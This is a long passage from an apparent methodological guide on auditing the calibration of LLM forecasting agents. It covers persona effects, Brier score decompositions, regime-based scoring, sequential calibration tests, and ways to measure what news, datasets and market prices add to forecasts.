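In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, once per round with each of 2,368 economic personas. For comparison, they also ran the same prompt 100 times per round without a persona. The typical error in forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment differed by 0.01 percentage points between the two conditions (p = 0.31). The forecasts also varied little across personas. For current-year inflation, the standard deviation was 0.03 points, compared with 0.16 among the human experts.

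This result is weaker evidence about a persona such as "veteran lobbyist" than the number of personas suggests. Iadisernia and Camassa kept only neutral descriptions of experts in European monetary policy and removed anyone described as a critic or an optimist. All the personas also received the same press release and economic data. Because 44 of the 50 rounds fell before 2024, the model may have known many of the outcomes from its training. The forecasts were single figures, so the study did not test whether personas change stated probabilities.

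Iadisernia and Camassa also cite a contrary result. When Anne Lundgaard Hansen, John Horton and others simulated the equivalent American survey, replacing detailed personas with a generic forecaster made the forecasts measurably less accurate. Those personas described the survey's real participants, including their education and employers. These details could lead the model to use what it learned in training about a forecaster's institution, so the persona might supply information as well as a role.

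*Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses panels of AI personas to estimate risks. Replacing the original panel with five similar superforecaster personas moved the combined estimates by an average of 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points with Claude Opus 4.1. Human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. The direction of the change depended on the model, so a firm cannot assume that a persona that raises one model's estimates will raise another's. These figures don't show which panel was closer to the truth.

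### Shifting probabilities or adding information

A persona can change an agent's forecasts without adding any new information. Suppose an agent with no persona gives 200 events a 70% chance, and 140 of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.21. With the "veteran lobbyist" persona, the agent gives all 200 events an 80% chance. The persona has only shifted the probabilities, and the score worsens to 0.22. If the original forecasts had been 10 points too low, the same shift would have improved the score, but the firm could have made that correction with a formula.

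Now suppose the "cautious economist" forecasts 80% for 100 of the events, of which 80 happen, and 60% for the other 100, of which 60 happen. Its average forecast is still 70%, but its Brier score is 0.20. This persona has separated more likely events from less likely ones. No correction to the original forecasts could have done that, because they were all the same. Since the sources are identical, the improvement must come from how the model used the information it had, perhaps because the role led it to apply knowledge it would otherwise have ignored.

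To tell the two cases apart, the auditor can fit a logistic model to the settled questions:

Log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds without persona + c × log-odds with persona

If c is clearly above zero, the persona's forecasts help to predict outcomes even when the original forecasts are known. If the persona only shifts or stretches the original log-odds, adjusting a and b has the same effect as including the persona's forecasts, so the data cannot determine c.

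Random variation between runs can create a false positive in this test. Each run contains some noise, so adding a second run of the same instructions usually improves the prediction even though it adds no new point of view. The auditor should therefore fit the same model again, replacing the persona's forecasts with those from a second run without a persona, and compare the two versions on questions that neither was fitted to. The persona adds information only if its forecasts improve the prediction more than the second run does.

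### Averaging over personas

The firm may not need to choose a persona if it can average them all. For any set of personas that answer the same questions,

Average of their Brier scores = Brier score of the average forecast + average variance between their forecasts

If two personas give an event 70% and 90% and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05. The average forecast of 80% scores 0.04, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance between the two forecasts. Because variance is never negative, the average forecast never scores worse than the personas do on average. Murphy proves the corresponding inequality for repeated runs. The average forecast can still score worse than the best persona or the agent with no persona.

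The formula also means that averaging reduces error only slightly when the personas agree. It holds for the squared error of any numerical forecast, including those in Iadisernia and Camassa's survey. Their personas' forecasts of current-year inflation had a standard deviation of 0.03 points, so the variance was 0.0009. The typical error up to 2023 was about 0.2 points, which is 0.04 when squared, so averaging the forecasts would have reduced the squared error by only about 2%.

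A fair test compares the average of five personas with the average of five runs without a persona, since repeated runs also benefit from averaging. Given the run-to-run variation in Murphy's tests, averaging five plain runs would improve the Brier score by about 0.007 without the running summary and by about 0.0007 with it. Personas are worth including only if they improve the score by more than this, which they could do if they make different mistakes, as an economist and a lobbyist might on a tariff bill. If their forecasts differ no more than repeated runs do, the firm can average plain runs and avoid writing and auditing four sets of instructions.

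## Checking calibration across regimes

An agent that wins a paired comparison does so on one mix of questions during one period. If markets were calm throughout, its 70% forecasts may come true less often once prices become volatile. The firm needs to know how each agent's calibration varies between regimes, and to notice when markets enter a regime that its record doesn't cover.

### Rules for assigning a regime

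A program must be able to apply the rule that assigns a forecast to a regime when the forecast is made. Horizon should therefore be measured in days to the question's deadline, not days until the question settles. A question about whether a bill will pass by December can settle early only as "yes", so grouping forecasts by time to settlement would make even a calibrated agent's forecasts look too low at short horizons and too high at long ones.

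The rule for sorting questions by subject is a fixed list of categories with written definitions. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) sorted 3,000 settled Polymarket questions into nine subjects. Of the roughly 1,500 that settled after the end of June 2025, 745 fell under "other". A leftover category that large hides any differences within it, so the firm should split it before any outcomes are known.

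Growth is harder to define, because a rising series looks the same whether or not it is about to collapse. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, faced this problem in questions about a strategy game in which computer players build empires. They called a type of question "disruptable" if the quantity being forecast often declined across all the games. A player's treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of games, and territory, population and number of cities declined in 35–48%. The number of technologies could never fall. They fixed this grouping before looking at how forecasting accuracy varied by type of question.

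The firm could write a similar rule for epidemics or prices, requiring that the last eight weekly values rose by growing amounts and that at least a third of earlier series of the same kind later fell by 40% from their peak. It should check the second condition using only series that had ended before the forecast date.

### Why outcomes cannot define a regime

After a shock, people want to know how the agent did on the surprising events, but even a calibrated agent will look overconfident on them. Suppose the agent gives each of 100 events an 80% chance, and 80 happen. The surprises are the 20 that didn't happen, where the average forecast was 80% and the observed frequency is zero. A calibrated agent that said 60% would also look overconfident on its surprises. Only a forecaster who habitually bets on the unlikely outcome does well in this group.

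Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes that had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew everything that could be known about each outcome in advance, another always forecast the long-run average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to the first one's forecast every time. They then repeated the comparison on the highest 5% of outcomes:

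| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

A firm that chose its agents by their record in crises would pick the one with the most extreme forecasts. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that this practice also gives forecasters a reason to predict crises too often, since nobody scores the false alarms.

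A mechanical rule for labeling regimes doesn't help if it uses information from after the forecast. Suppose an agent gives a 70% chance, each quarter, that a share index will rise, and it rises in 70 of 100 quarters. A program labels 30 quarters turbulent because prices swung widely during them. Shares tend to do worse in turbulent quarters, so the index rose in 12 of those 30, or 40%, against 58 of the 70 calm quarters, or 83%. The agent now appears overconfident in turbulent quarters and underconfident in calm ones, but nobody could have known at the start of a quarter whether it would be turbulent. A fair label could use volatility from the day before the forecast.

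Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. To find out how well an agent forecasts crashes, the firm can take every forecast of at least a 10% chance of a crash and count how many crashes followed.

### When base rates differ between regimes

Even properly defined regimes can distort a pooled score. For example, two regimes might have equal numbers of questions, with 10% of events happening in the first and 70% in the second. A forecaster given only these two rates would assign a probability of 10% to every event in the first regime and 70% to every event in the second.

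| | Base rate | Brier score | UNC | RES | Skill against base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First regime | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Second regime | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled | 40% | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.375 |

Within each regime, the forecaster cannot tell which questions are more likely to resolve yes. Pooling the regimes compares it with a constant forecast of 40%, which is 30 points from the base rate in each regime. This gives it a RES of 0.3² = 0.09, which is just the variance of the base rates between regimes.

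Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, illustrated this with an imaginary planet that has two islands where the weather can't be predicted. Forecasters can only draw at random from each island's usual range of temperatures. As the simulated islands' climates grew more different, the measured skill at forecasting above-zero temperatures, pooled across both islands, rose even though the forecasts had not improved. With very different climates, the pooled skill was nearly perfect, which would make it hard to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

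Their remedy is to score each regime against its own base rate, then average the skill scores, weighted by the number of questions. This correctly gives zero in the example. A simpler fix is to use the average Brier score of the regime base rates as the reference, which is 0.15 here. It also gives zero in the example, but one regime can still dominate the result. Suppose an agent has no skill in a regime where 2% of events happen and a skill of 0.6 in an equally large one where half of them do. The simpler fix gives a skill of 0.56, because nearly all the uncertainty is in the second regime, while averaging the two skill scores gives 0.30.

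The distortion also appears in real weather data. Hamill and Juras took 25 winters of American forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day and computed their equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they scored areas with similar rainfall separately and averaged the results.

Averaging skill scores works badly in small regimes, as they acknowledge. In a regime of 20 questions with one event, always forecasting the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.0475, and a single 90% forecast of an event that doesn't happen lowers the agent's skill there by 0.85. The firm can use the simpler fix for small regimes or shrink the regime's estimate towards the overall one. In either case, it should first test its scoring program on a made-up forecaster that always gives the regime's base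 rate, and confirm that the skill is zero.

Paired comparisons of Brier scores avoid this fault, because both agents face the same mixture of questions.

### Evidence by subject and horizon

Li and colleagues gave six models only the text of each question, with no search and no market price. On the later questions, the four versions of Claude had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Scores varied much more between subjects than between versions. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports.

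Base rates may differ between subjects, so these gaps don't show that the model has more skill at forecasting weather. Some subjects also have few questions. On the same 34 geopolitical questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and its successor Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, but five confident misses would be enough to produce that gap.

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, studied horizon directly. Ten models forecast 150 markets on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, at five points in each market's life. The models could search for older news but could not see the price. These are the skill scores of three of them, with the market price as the baseline:

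| Point in the market's life | Opening | 25% | 50% | 75% | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

Four of the ten models beat the market when it opened, and none did just before it closed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found the same pattern on another set of markets, where some models beat the price at long horizons but the market reacted faster to late news.

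An agent's skill score can fall as the deadline approaches even while its forecasts improve. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that models' Brier scores generally improved towards the end, but the market's improved more. If the market scores 0.020 just before closing and the agent scores 0.037, the agent's skill is −0.85, though both forecasts are excellent. Lee and colleagues also measured time as a share of each market's life, and the markets lasted between 2 and 337 days. The halfway point could be one day from the end or more than five months, so an audit should measure time in days.

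Regimes can be defined by the market's uncertainty, because the price is known at the time of the forecast. When the price was within 10 points of 50%, seven of the ten models beat the market, and Claude's skill was +0.301. When it was above 90% or below 10%, all ten lost to the market, with skills from −0.692 to −1.680. Part of this contrast comes from how the Brier score works. A price of exactly 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so any real information improves on it, whereas a calibrated price of 95% scores about 0.05 on average and leaves little room for improvement. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and their 129 near-even cases include repeated forecasts on the same markets.

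None of these scores measures calibration by itself. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) does so for human prediction markets, using the slope of log-odds. For sports, the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10 in the last 48 hours, close to calibrated, but reached 1.74 more than a month ahead. With a slope of 1.74 and no bias toward either outcome, events priced at 70% would happen about 81% of the time. Political prices were underconfident at nearly all horizons, with slopes up to 1.83. An agent that copies prices would reproduce these errors, and a single correction fitted to all horizons would be wrong at most horizons.

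### Growth and the upper tail

Yes-or-no questions can miss an important kind of miscalibration altogether. Merrill and colleagues asked models for a range of possible values, in the form of five quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is a value that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold z:

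CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

Here F(z) is the stated probability that the value will be at most z, and the bracketed term is 1 if the actual value y was at most z and 0 otherwise. They then correlated the models' ranks on this score with their ranks on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of general ability across standard tests. A positive correlation means more capable models forecast better.

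In the strategy game, the correlation across 28 models was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02) at the longest. The results for measles were almost the same. The models received the first 12 weeks of case counts from an outbreak, for 1,339 combinations of American state and season between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead, crossed zero by eight weeks, and was −0.41 at 20 weeks.

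To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention reversed them. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62. With linear growth and the same kind of drop, the correlation was +0.61, so sudden falls alone don't explain the result. More capable models also didn't do worse on influenza, which grew less explosively than measles.

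The fault lay in the upper tail. More capable models raised their 90% quantile in response to the growth, but their 10% quantile hardly moved. Suppose weekly cases stand at 1,000, and two agents both give a 60% chance that they will be above 1,000 in 20 weeks. Agent A's 90% quantile is 4,000 and agent B's is 40,000. The outbreak fades and the count is 500. Both agents have a Brier score of 0.36 on the yes-or-no question. The standard penalty for a 90% quantile that turns out too high is a tenth of the excess, which is 350 for A and 3,950 for B. If cases had reached 60,000, B would have had the better score, so we need many outbreaks to tell which quantile was right.

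When Merrill and colleagues converted the same game forecasts into probabilities for a single threshold, the correlation between capability and accuracy on the disruptable questions changed from −0.50 by CRPS to +0.50 by Brier score. Auditors who scored only forecasts of whether the treasury would exceed one conventional level would have recommended the models with the worst upper tails.

The evidence has limits that matter to the firm. Merrill and colleagues also found the reversal in COVID-19 cases, American house prices and hyperinflation, but they selected those episodes by outcome, because growth had already broken down. They acknowledge this and rely on the measles data, which they did not select by severity, for a fairer picture. Most of the tests also used unlabelled numbers. When the models knew that the figures were COVID-19 cases in a named country, the correlation went from −0.49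 to +0.39. Naming the data did not help with hyperinflation, although the models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that Brazil's inflation might stabilise but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

The firm's agents normally know what they are forecasting, so their errors may be smaller. The firm should still ask about several thresholds for any quantity in the growth regime, such as whether cases will exceed 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000, and report the Brier score for each. It can also check whether about one in ten outcomes exceed the agent's 90% quantile. The threshold questions for a quantity share one outcome, so they belong in the same cluster.

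### Noticing a new regime

A new regime may have no label yet, and the auditor may first notice it when forecasts start to fail. Suppose the firm tests an agent every Friday, at the 5% level, on all the forecasts settled so far. A calibrated agent has a 5% chance of failing on any one Friday, but about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in a year. Testing only in December avoids the extra false alarms but delays the discovery of a new regime, and errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out by then.

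Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, use a test that allows the auditor to look as often as she likes. It works like a bet against the agent. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and suspects that events forecast at 70% now happen only 55% of the time. After each settled question she multiplies her money by the probability of the outcome under her suspicion, divided by its probability under the agent's forecast:

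Event happens: 0.55 ÷ 0.70 = 0.79

Event does not happen: 0.45 ÷ 0.30 = 1.50

If the agent is right, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 0.79 + 0.3 × 1.50 = 1, so she has no expected profit. The running product of the multipliers is a likelihood ratio. For a calibrated agent, the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many times she checks.

If the suspicion is correct, the money grows. Its logarithm rises on average by

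0.55 × ln(0.55 ÷ 0.70) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.30) = 0.050

per question. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, and 3.0 ÷ 0.050 gives a delay of about 60 settled questions. This is a rough figure, since luck matters a good deal. About half the time the alarm would come within 50 questions, and about one time in ten it would take 125 or more. The delay also depends heavily on the size of the fault:

| How often events forecast at 70% now happen | 65% | 60% | 55% | 40% |
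|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled questions needed, if the auditor bets on that figure | 520 | 133 | 60 | 16 |

The auditor rarely knows the right figure to bet on. If she bets on 55% and the true frequency is 65%, her money shrinks on average and the alarm will probably never sound. She can instead divide her money equally among three bets, say on 45%, 55% and 85%, and add up the results. The guarantee still holds, and the delay for a true frequency of 55% rises only to about 82 questions. Arnold and colleagues instead estimate the bet from earlier outcomes and update it as they go. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) does this for yes-or-no forecasts, assuming that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as those with lower ones. The test requires no guess about the form of the error, but in a standard simulation it detected miscalibration less often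 than the ordinary Hosmer–Lemeshow test.

A long calibrated period also slows the alarm, because the auditor loses money while the agent is calibrated. After 100 such questions at 70%, her unit has typically shrunk to about 0.01, and detecting a change to 55% would take about 155 questions instead of 60. Starting with a fresh unit every quarter avoids this carried-over loss. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a year below 5%, each of the four bets must then reach 80 before it raises an alarm, which takes about 88 questions from the start of a quarter.

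Arnold and colleagues tested their method on about five years of weather forecasts for 22 German stations. For wind speed in Schwerin, the pooled record looked calibrated, but the running product had passed 10 million by the end of 2011 and then fell almost to zero. The forecasts had been biased in one direction until then and in the other afterwards. A falling product can therefore mean that the error has changed rather than disappeared. On Helgoland, evidence against the temperature forecasts built up only from January to June each year, which revealed a seasonal bias.

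Multiplying the results is valid only if each question is a fair new bet once the earlier ones have settled. Five questions about one tariff negotiation don't meet this condition, so the auditor can average their multipliers and treat the average as one bet, which is valid however the questions are correlated. Forecasts with overlapping horizons raise the same problem if the same news affects them. For a regular series, Arnold and colleagues split the forecasts into sequences without overlap and average the sequences' products. For forecasts that settle k steps ahead, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives a stricter limit of e × ln(k) ÷ 0.05 at the 5% level, where e is about 2.718. With weekly forecasts that settle eight weeks later, the limit is 113 instead of 20, and each sequence contains only an eighth of the forecasts.

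### While the evidence accumulates

If five independent questions settle each week, 60 will take 12 weeks to settle. Forecasts made two months ahead don't begin to settle until two months after the change, so the firm could go nearly five months before the alarm goes off. It can shorten the wait by adding questions on the same subjects that settle within a week. These short questions won't prove that the longer forecasts are sound, since calibration varies with horizon, but a failure among them is an early warning.

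A firm can detect some regime changes without waiting for outcomes. If volatility was never above 30 in the agent's record and is now 45, the firm has no evidence of how well calibrated the agent is in these conditions and should label the new forecasts "untested". A sudden widening of the gap between the agent's forecasts and the market price is another sign of change, though it doesn't show which is wrong.

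For untested conditions, Lee and colleagues suggest that the firm use the market price by default and the agent only where its record supports it. This is reasonable close to the deadline, where every model they tested did worse than the price, but less so for distant events, whose prices may also be miscalibrated. If there is no market, the firm can check whether its decision would still make sense if a 70% forecast really meant 55%. A purchase that breaks even at 50% passes this check, but one that breaks even at 65% should be delayed or made smaller. The firm should write down these rules, and how it will respond to an alarm, before it needs them.

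## Finding what each information source contributes

An agent's record also depends on what it could read. News archives, search services and datasets cost money, so the firm wants to know which of them improve its forecasts. The log lists the sources the agent opened for each question, but comparing the Brier scores of forecasts made with and without a given source can be misleading. If the agent searches more when a question is hard, a helpful source can appear to make forecasts worse.

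Suppose the agent answers 50 easy questions from memory, with a Brier score of 0.05, and searches the news for 50 hard ones, with a score of 0.18. Without the news, it would have scored 0.24 on the hard questions. The news improved those forecasts by 0.06, but in the log, forecasts made with news score 0.13 worse than those made from memory.

The bias can also make a source look better than it is. If an agent lists a source only when it found something decisive there, forecasts that followed fruitless searches are counted as made without the source. Comparing only questions with similar market prices and horizons removes part of the distortion, but the record may omit some of the agent's reasons for searching.

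### What the logs leave open

A log lists the pages an agent opened, but not the forecast it would have given without them. Murphy includes one run in which an agent forecast whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The agent started at 50%, fell to 5% after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail, and rose to 65% after it read about the executive order on the new name. It stayed at 65% through seven more search steps, then submitted 28%.

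According to Murphy, the final drop came from two doubts about the site's maps that the model had put together from material it had already read, not from a new search result. The event did not happen, so the drop improved the forecast, but the log does not show how much each page contributed to that improvement. Four other runs on the same question took different search paths, and the five forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 points.

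Comparing two agents doesn't isolate the effect of an information source if the agents also differ in procedure. If a team of debating agents with news search beats a single agent without it, the debate, the news or both could be responsible. Similarly, if the bots that search most widely score best in a tournament, the reason may be that their builders also paid for better models.

A change meant to affect only the procedure can also change the information a forecaster receives. Murphy's running summary, which improved the forecasts of two of three models, may have worked by producing better search queries, but he could not check this with his set-up. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov avoided this problem by giving all five arrangements they tested the same price data and no search. A firm that wants to test both procedure and information has to run each procedure with each set of sources, using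 saved copies of the same articles.

### Information lost and information missing

An agent may read dozens of pages and return a single number, so its forecast can leave out much of what it read. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, describe calibration as relative to the information that the forecast keeps. Their decomposition compares three probabilities for each event. S is the stated forecast, C is how often events with that forecast happen, and Q is the probability of the event given everything the agent could have read:

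Brier score = average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q(1 − Q)

The term with S and C is REL. The term with C and Q is lost information, meaning information that the sources contained but the forecast did not reflect. The last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if a forecaster used the same sources perfectly.

In their example, half of the events have a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance, and the available information shows which are which. A forecaster who ignores it and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, because half of all the events happen. The Brier score is 0.25, which divides as follows:

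REL = (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0

Lost information = (0.5 − 0.9)² = (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16

Remaining uncertainty = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

The agent that gave a 70% chance to both central bank and legislative questions had the same fault. Its pooled decomposition did not show that 0.04 of its Brier score came from failing to use information about the topic.

The ordinary decomposition into UNC, REL and RES cannot separate lost information from remaining uncertainty, because UNC − RES is the sum of the two. A constant 50% forecast has a RES of zero, but RES would also be zero if the events were coin tosses that no information could help predict.

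The distinction matters because recalibration can reduce only REL. To recover lost information, the firm has to change how the agent uses its sources, and to reduce the remaining uncertainty, it needs a new source. Suppose a new dataset splits the events with a 90% chance into equal groups with chances of 100% and 80%, and those with a 10% chance into equal groups with chances of 0% and 20%. An agent that used the dataset well could then reduce the remaining uncertainty from 0.09 to 0.08.

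Murphy's results contain a likely example of each problem. On questions about share prices, his agent's Brier Index was 49.6%, about the same as always saying 50%. He attributes this to share prices moving almost at random, in which case there was little information for the agent to miss. He handed the French temperature questions to a statistical model because the language model struggled to interpret the raw figures. The statistical model did better by counting how often past temperatures at the same time of year had exceeded the threshold, so the data did contain information that the language model had failed to extract.

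Estimating lost information directly requires a value for Q. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a powerful reference model as a stand-in, but if the firm had a model that gave accurate probabilities for policy events, it would not need the agent. The firm can instead give the agent a source or withhold it, and measure how the forecasts change.

### Withholding a source

The simplest experiment can run during normal operation. For each new question, a program randomly allows or blocks the agent's access to the source. Hard questions are then equally likely to fall into either group, so a difference between the groups' Brier scores is due to the source or to chance.

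The auditor has to compare the groups by what the program offered, not by what the agent opened, because moving the questions on which the agent ignored the source into the other group would bring back the original bias. If the agent uses the source on only some questions, this comparison understates the source's value on those questions. Suppose the group with the source scores 0.008 better and the agent opened the source on 40% of that group's questions. If an unopened source has no effect on the forecast, the average gain where the agent used it is 0.008 ÷ 0.4 = 0.02.

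Randomly withholding a source requires many questions, because the groups with and without the source contain different questions. If squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a gain of 0.02 80% of the time takes about 3,100 questions in total. Running the agent twice on every question at the same moment, with and without the source, is far more precise. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.09, about 160 questions are enough to detect the same gain at the same rate. Both figures assume independent questions and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

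Withholding a source can also change how the agent uses the others. Murphy's agent has at most ten steps for each question, so without one tool it can use more of them on another. A paired test therefore measures what the source adds when this agent also has the other sources, not how much information the source contains. The firm normally wants to know this added value before it renews a subscription.

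The total Brier score can still mislead, because an agent can overreact to a useful source. Suppose half of all events happen and an agent without the source always says 50%. The source separates events with a 60% chance from events with a 40% chance. The table shows three ways in which the agent might respond:

| Forecasts with the source | REL | RES | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
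| 60% or 40% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

An agent that says 80% or 20% scores worse than it did without the source, but its resolution (RES) has risen, so the source did add information. Correcting the probabilities would bring the score down to 0.24. A firm that looked only at the total score would miss this and cancel the subscription. If RES falls when the agent gets a source, the source is distracting the agent, and correcting the probabilities will not restore the lost resolution.

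An agent with a news source will probably use more distinct probabilities than one without, so the auditor should compare the bias-corrected terms. The auditor also should not read much into a 0.01 change in RES measured on fewer than several hundred questions.

### When news makes forecasts worse

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, ran a paired test of news. They gave four models from 2025 the same 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, first without any outside information and then with up to ten news snippets from before the question's creation date. They removed later articles that had slipped through the search engine's date limit. Each of six subjects had 25 questions. Averaging the four models' results gives these shares of correct yes-or-no answers:

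| Subject | Without news | With news | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +12 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +7 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −10 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −14 |

Across all subjects, the share fell from about 64% to 62%, so without the breakdown an auditor might have concluded that news hardly matters. The breakdown is uncertain, though, because a change of 12 points is three questions per model, and models that read the same snippets are likely to make the same mistakes.

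The harm may also depend on the model. GPT-5, the newest of the four, did not lose accuracy in any subject when given the news, and in four subjects it answered one or two more questions correctly. The losses in entertainment and technology came from the three older models. The finding is a good reason for a firm to test news by subject, but weak evidence that entertainment news would harm a current agent.

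Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but these are less reliable. They asked models for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 without specifying whether the confidence referred to the answer or to "yes". In their examples, one model answers "no" with a confidence of 0.34 and another with 0.85. Their scoring formula treats the number as the probability of "yes", so a correct "no" given with 85% confidence in that answer would score 0.72 instead of 0.02. This may be why GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40, much worse than always forecasting 50%.

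The models' written reasoning shows three ways in which news led them astray. Karkar and Chopra illustrate each with a question that the model got right without news and wrong with it, but they do not count how often each occurred:

- **Rumours.** One question asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. The model changed its answer to "yes" after reading headlines that such a rise was likely, although the question required the tariffs to be in force.
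- **Recency.** Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, the model switched to "yes" after reading about record highs in the preceding days.
- **Shifted definitions.** A question asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. Most of the snippets were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered about that instead.

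These faults should affect the Brier score differently. An agent that treats rumours as fact will tend to give dramatic events too high a probability, and one that gives too much weight to recent headlines will make forecasts that are too extreme. Both faults raise REL, but a correction can remove much of the increase if the errors are consistent. A forecast about the wrong event has little connection with the outcome, so it lowers RES. The firm can reduce such errors by having the agent restate the question and its settlement rule before each search, or by discarding articles about a different subject.

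### Sources that overlap

Testing each source separately is not enough if several contain the same information. Suppose half of all events happen, and that news and a dataset each point to the right outcome 80% of the time, with independent errors. An agent with one source should say 80% or 20%. An agent with both should say 94% or 6% when they agree, which they do 68% of the time, and 50% when they don't. If it is calibrated throughout, the results are:

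| Sources | RES | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.250 |
| News only | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Dataset only | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Both | 0.132 | 0.118 |

Removing either source from the agent that has both worsens its Brier score by only 0.042, because the other source makes up for much of the loss. If the dataset merely repeated the news, removing either one alone would not change the score. An auditor who removed one source at a time would then conclude that both were worthless, and a firm that cancelled both would see its Brier score worsen by 0.09.

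Murphy found an overlap of this kind with base rates. For data questions, he could give his agent the past frequency of "yes" for each question type. Submitting these frequencies as forecasts gave a Brier Index of 58.3%, well above the 50% from always forecasting 50%. Giving them to the agent made a negligible difference, which he attributes to the agent finding better data itself.

A factorial design reveals such overlaps because it runs the agent with every combination of sources, as Wang and colleagues did with their archive and web search. Two sources need four conditions, three need eight and five need 32, so the firm should test only sources it might realistically drop. All conditions can use the same questions, so adding conditions requires more runs but no waiting for more outcomes.

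An auditor can also use the results of a factorial design to divide the credit among the sources. In the example, news improves the score by 0.090 if the agent gets it first and by 0.042 if the agent already has the dataset. The average over the two orders, which economists call the Shapley value, is 0.066. The dataset gets the same credit, and the two add up to the full improvement of 0.132. With three sources there are six possible orders, but the eight conditions of the factorial design supply all the scores needed.

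The average is a fair way to share a budget between the teams that maintain the sources, but not a good way to decide whether to buy another source. A firm that already has the news would gain 0.042 from the dataset, not 0.066, and should judge the dataset's price by the smaller figure.

Some firms run a separate agent for each source and average the forecasts. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that combining calibrated forecasts generally doesn't produce a calibrated result. In the example, when both agents forecast 80%, the average is also 80%, but those events happen 94% of the time. Compared with a single agent that uses both sources, averaging leaves RES at 0.132 but raises REL from 0 to 0.014 and the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.131. The averaged forecast contains the same information as the single agent's forecast but is too cautious.

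### The market price as a source

A market price summarises what many other people know, so an agent that copies it can look well calibrated without adding any information. Only 12% of the events in Murphy's market questions happened, so always forecasting 12% would have scored about 0.106. The price supplied with each question scored 0.034 by itself, and his agent, which had both the price and search, scored 0.026, a difference that was not statistically significant. For some questions the agent could also look up prices until the day of the forecast, so part of its small lead could come from newer prices, although Murphy's impression is that the price lookup tool adds little to web search.

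An agent's citations are a poor guide to whether it relied on betting odds. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four agents with web search (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok) forecast all 104 matches about a day before kick-off. Claude mentioned the betting market in every forecast and Gemini in only 12%, but every agent's probabilities correlated at between 0.97 and 0.99 with those implied by the odds. Gemini may have read the odds without mentioning them, read articles that reflected them, or reached similar numbers from the teams' form and players. Only a test without the odds could distinguish these explanations.

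None of the agents had a better Brier score than the market, which scored 0.469 against 0.471 for the best agent. But a difference of 0.002 over 104 matches is no evidence that the market was better. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for a win, a draw and a loss, so a forecast of one third for each outcome would score 0.667. The market odds were opening prices, mostly from one bookmaker, so the agents may have seen newer prices than these.

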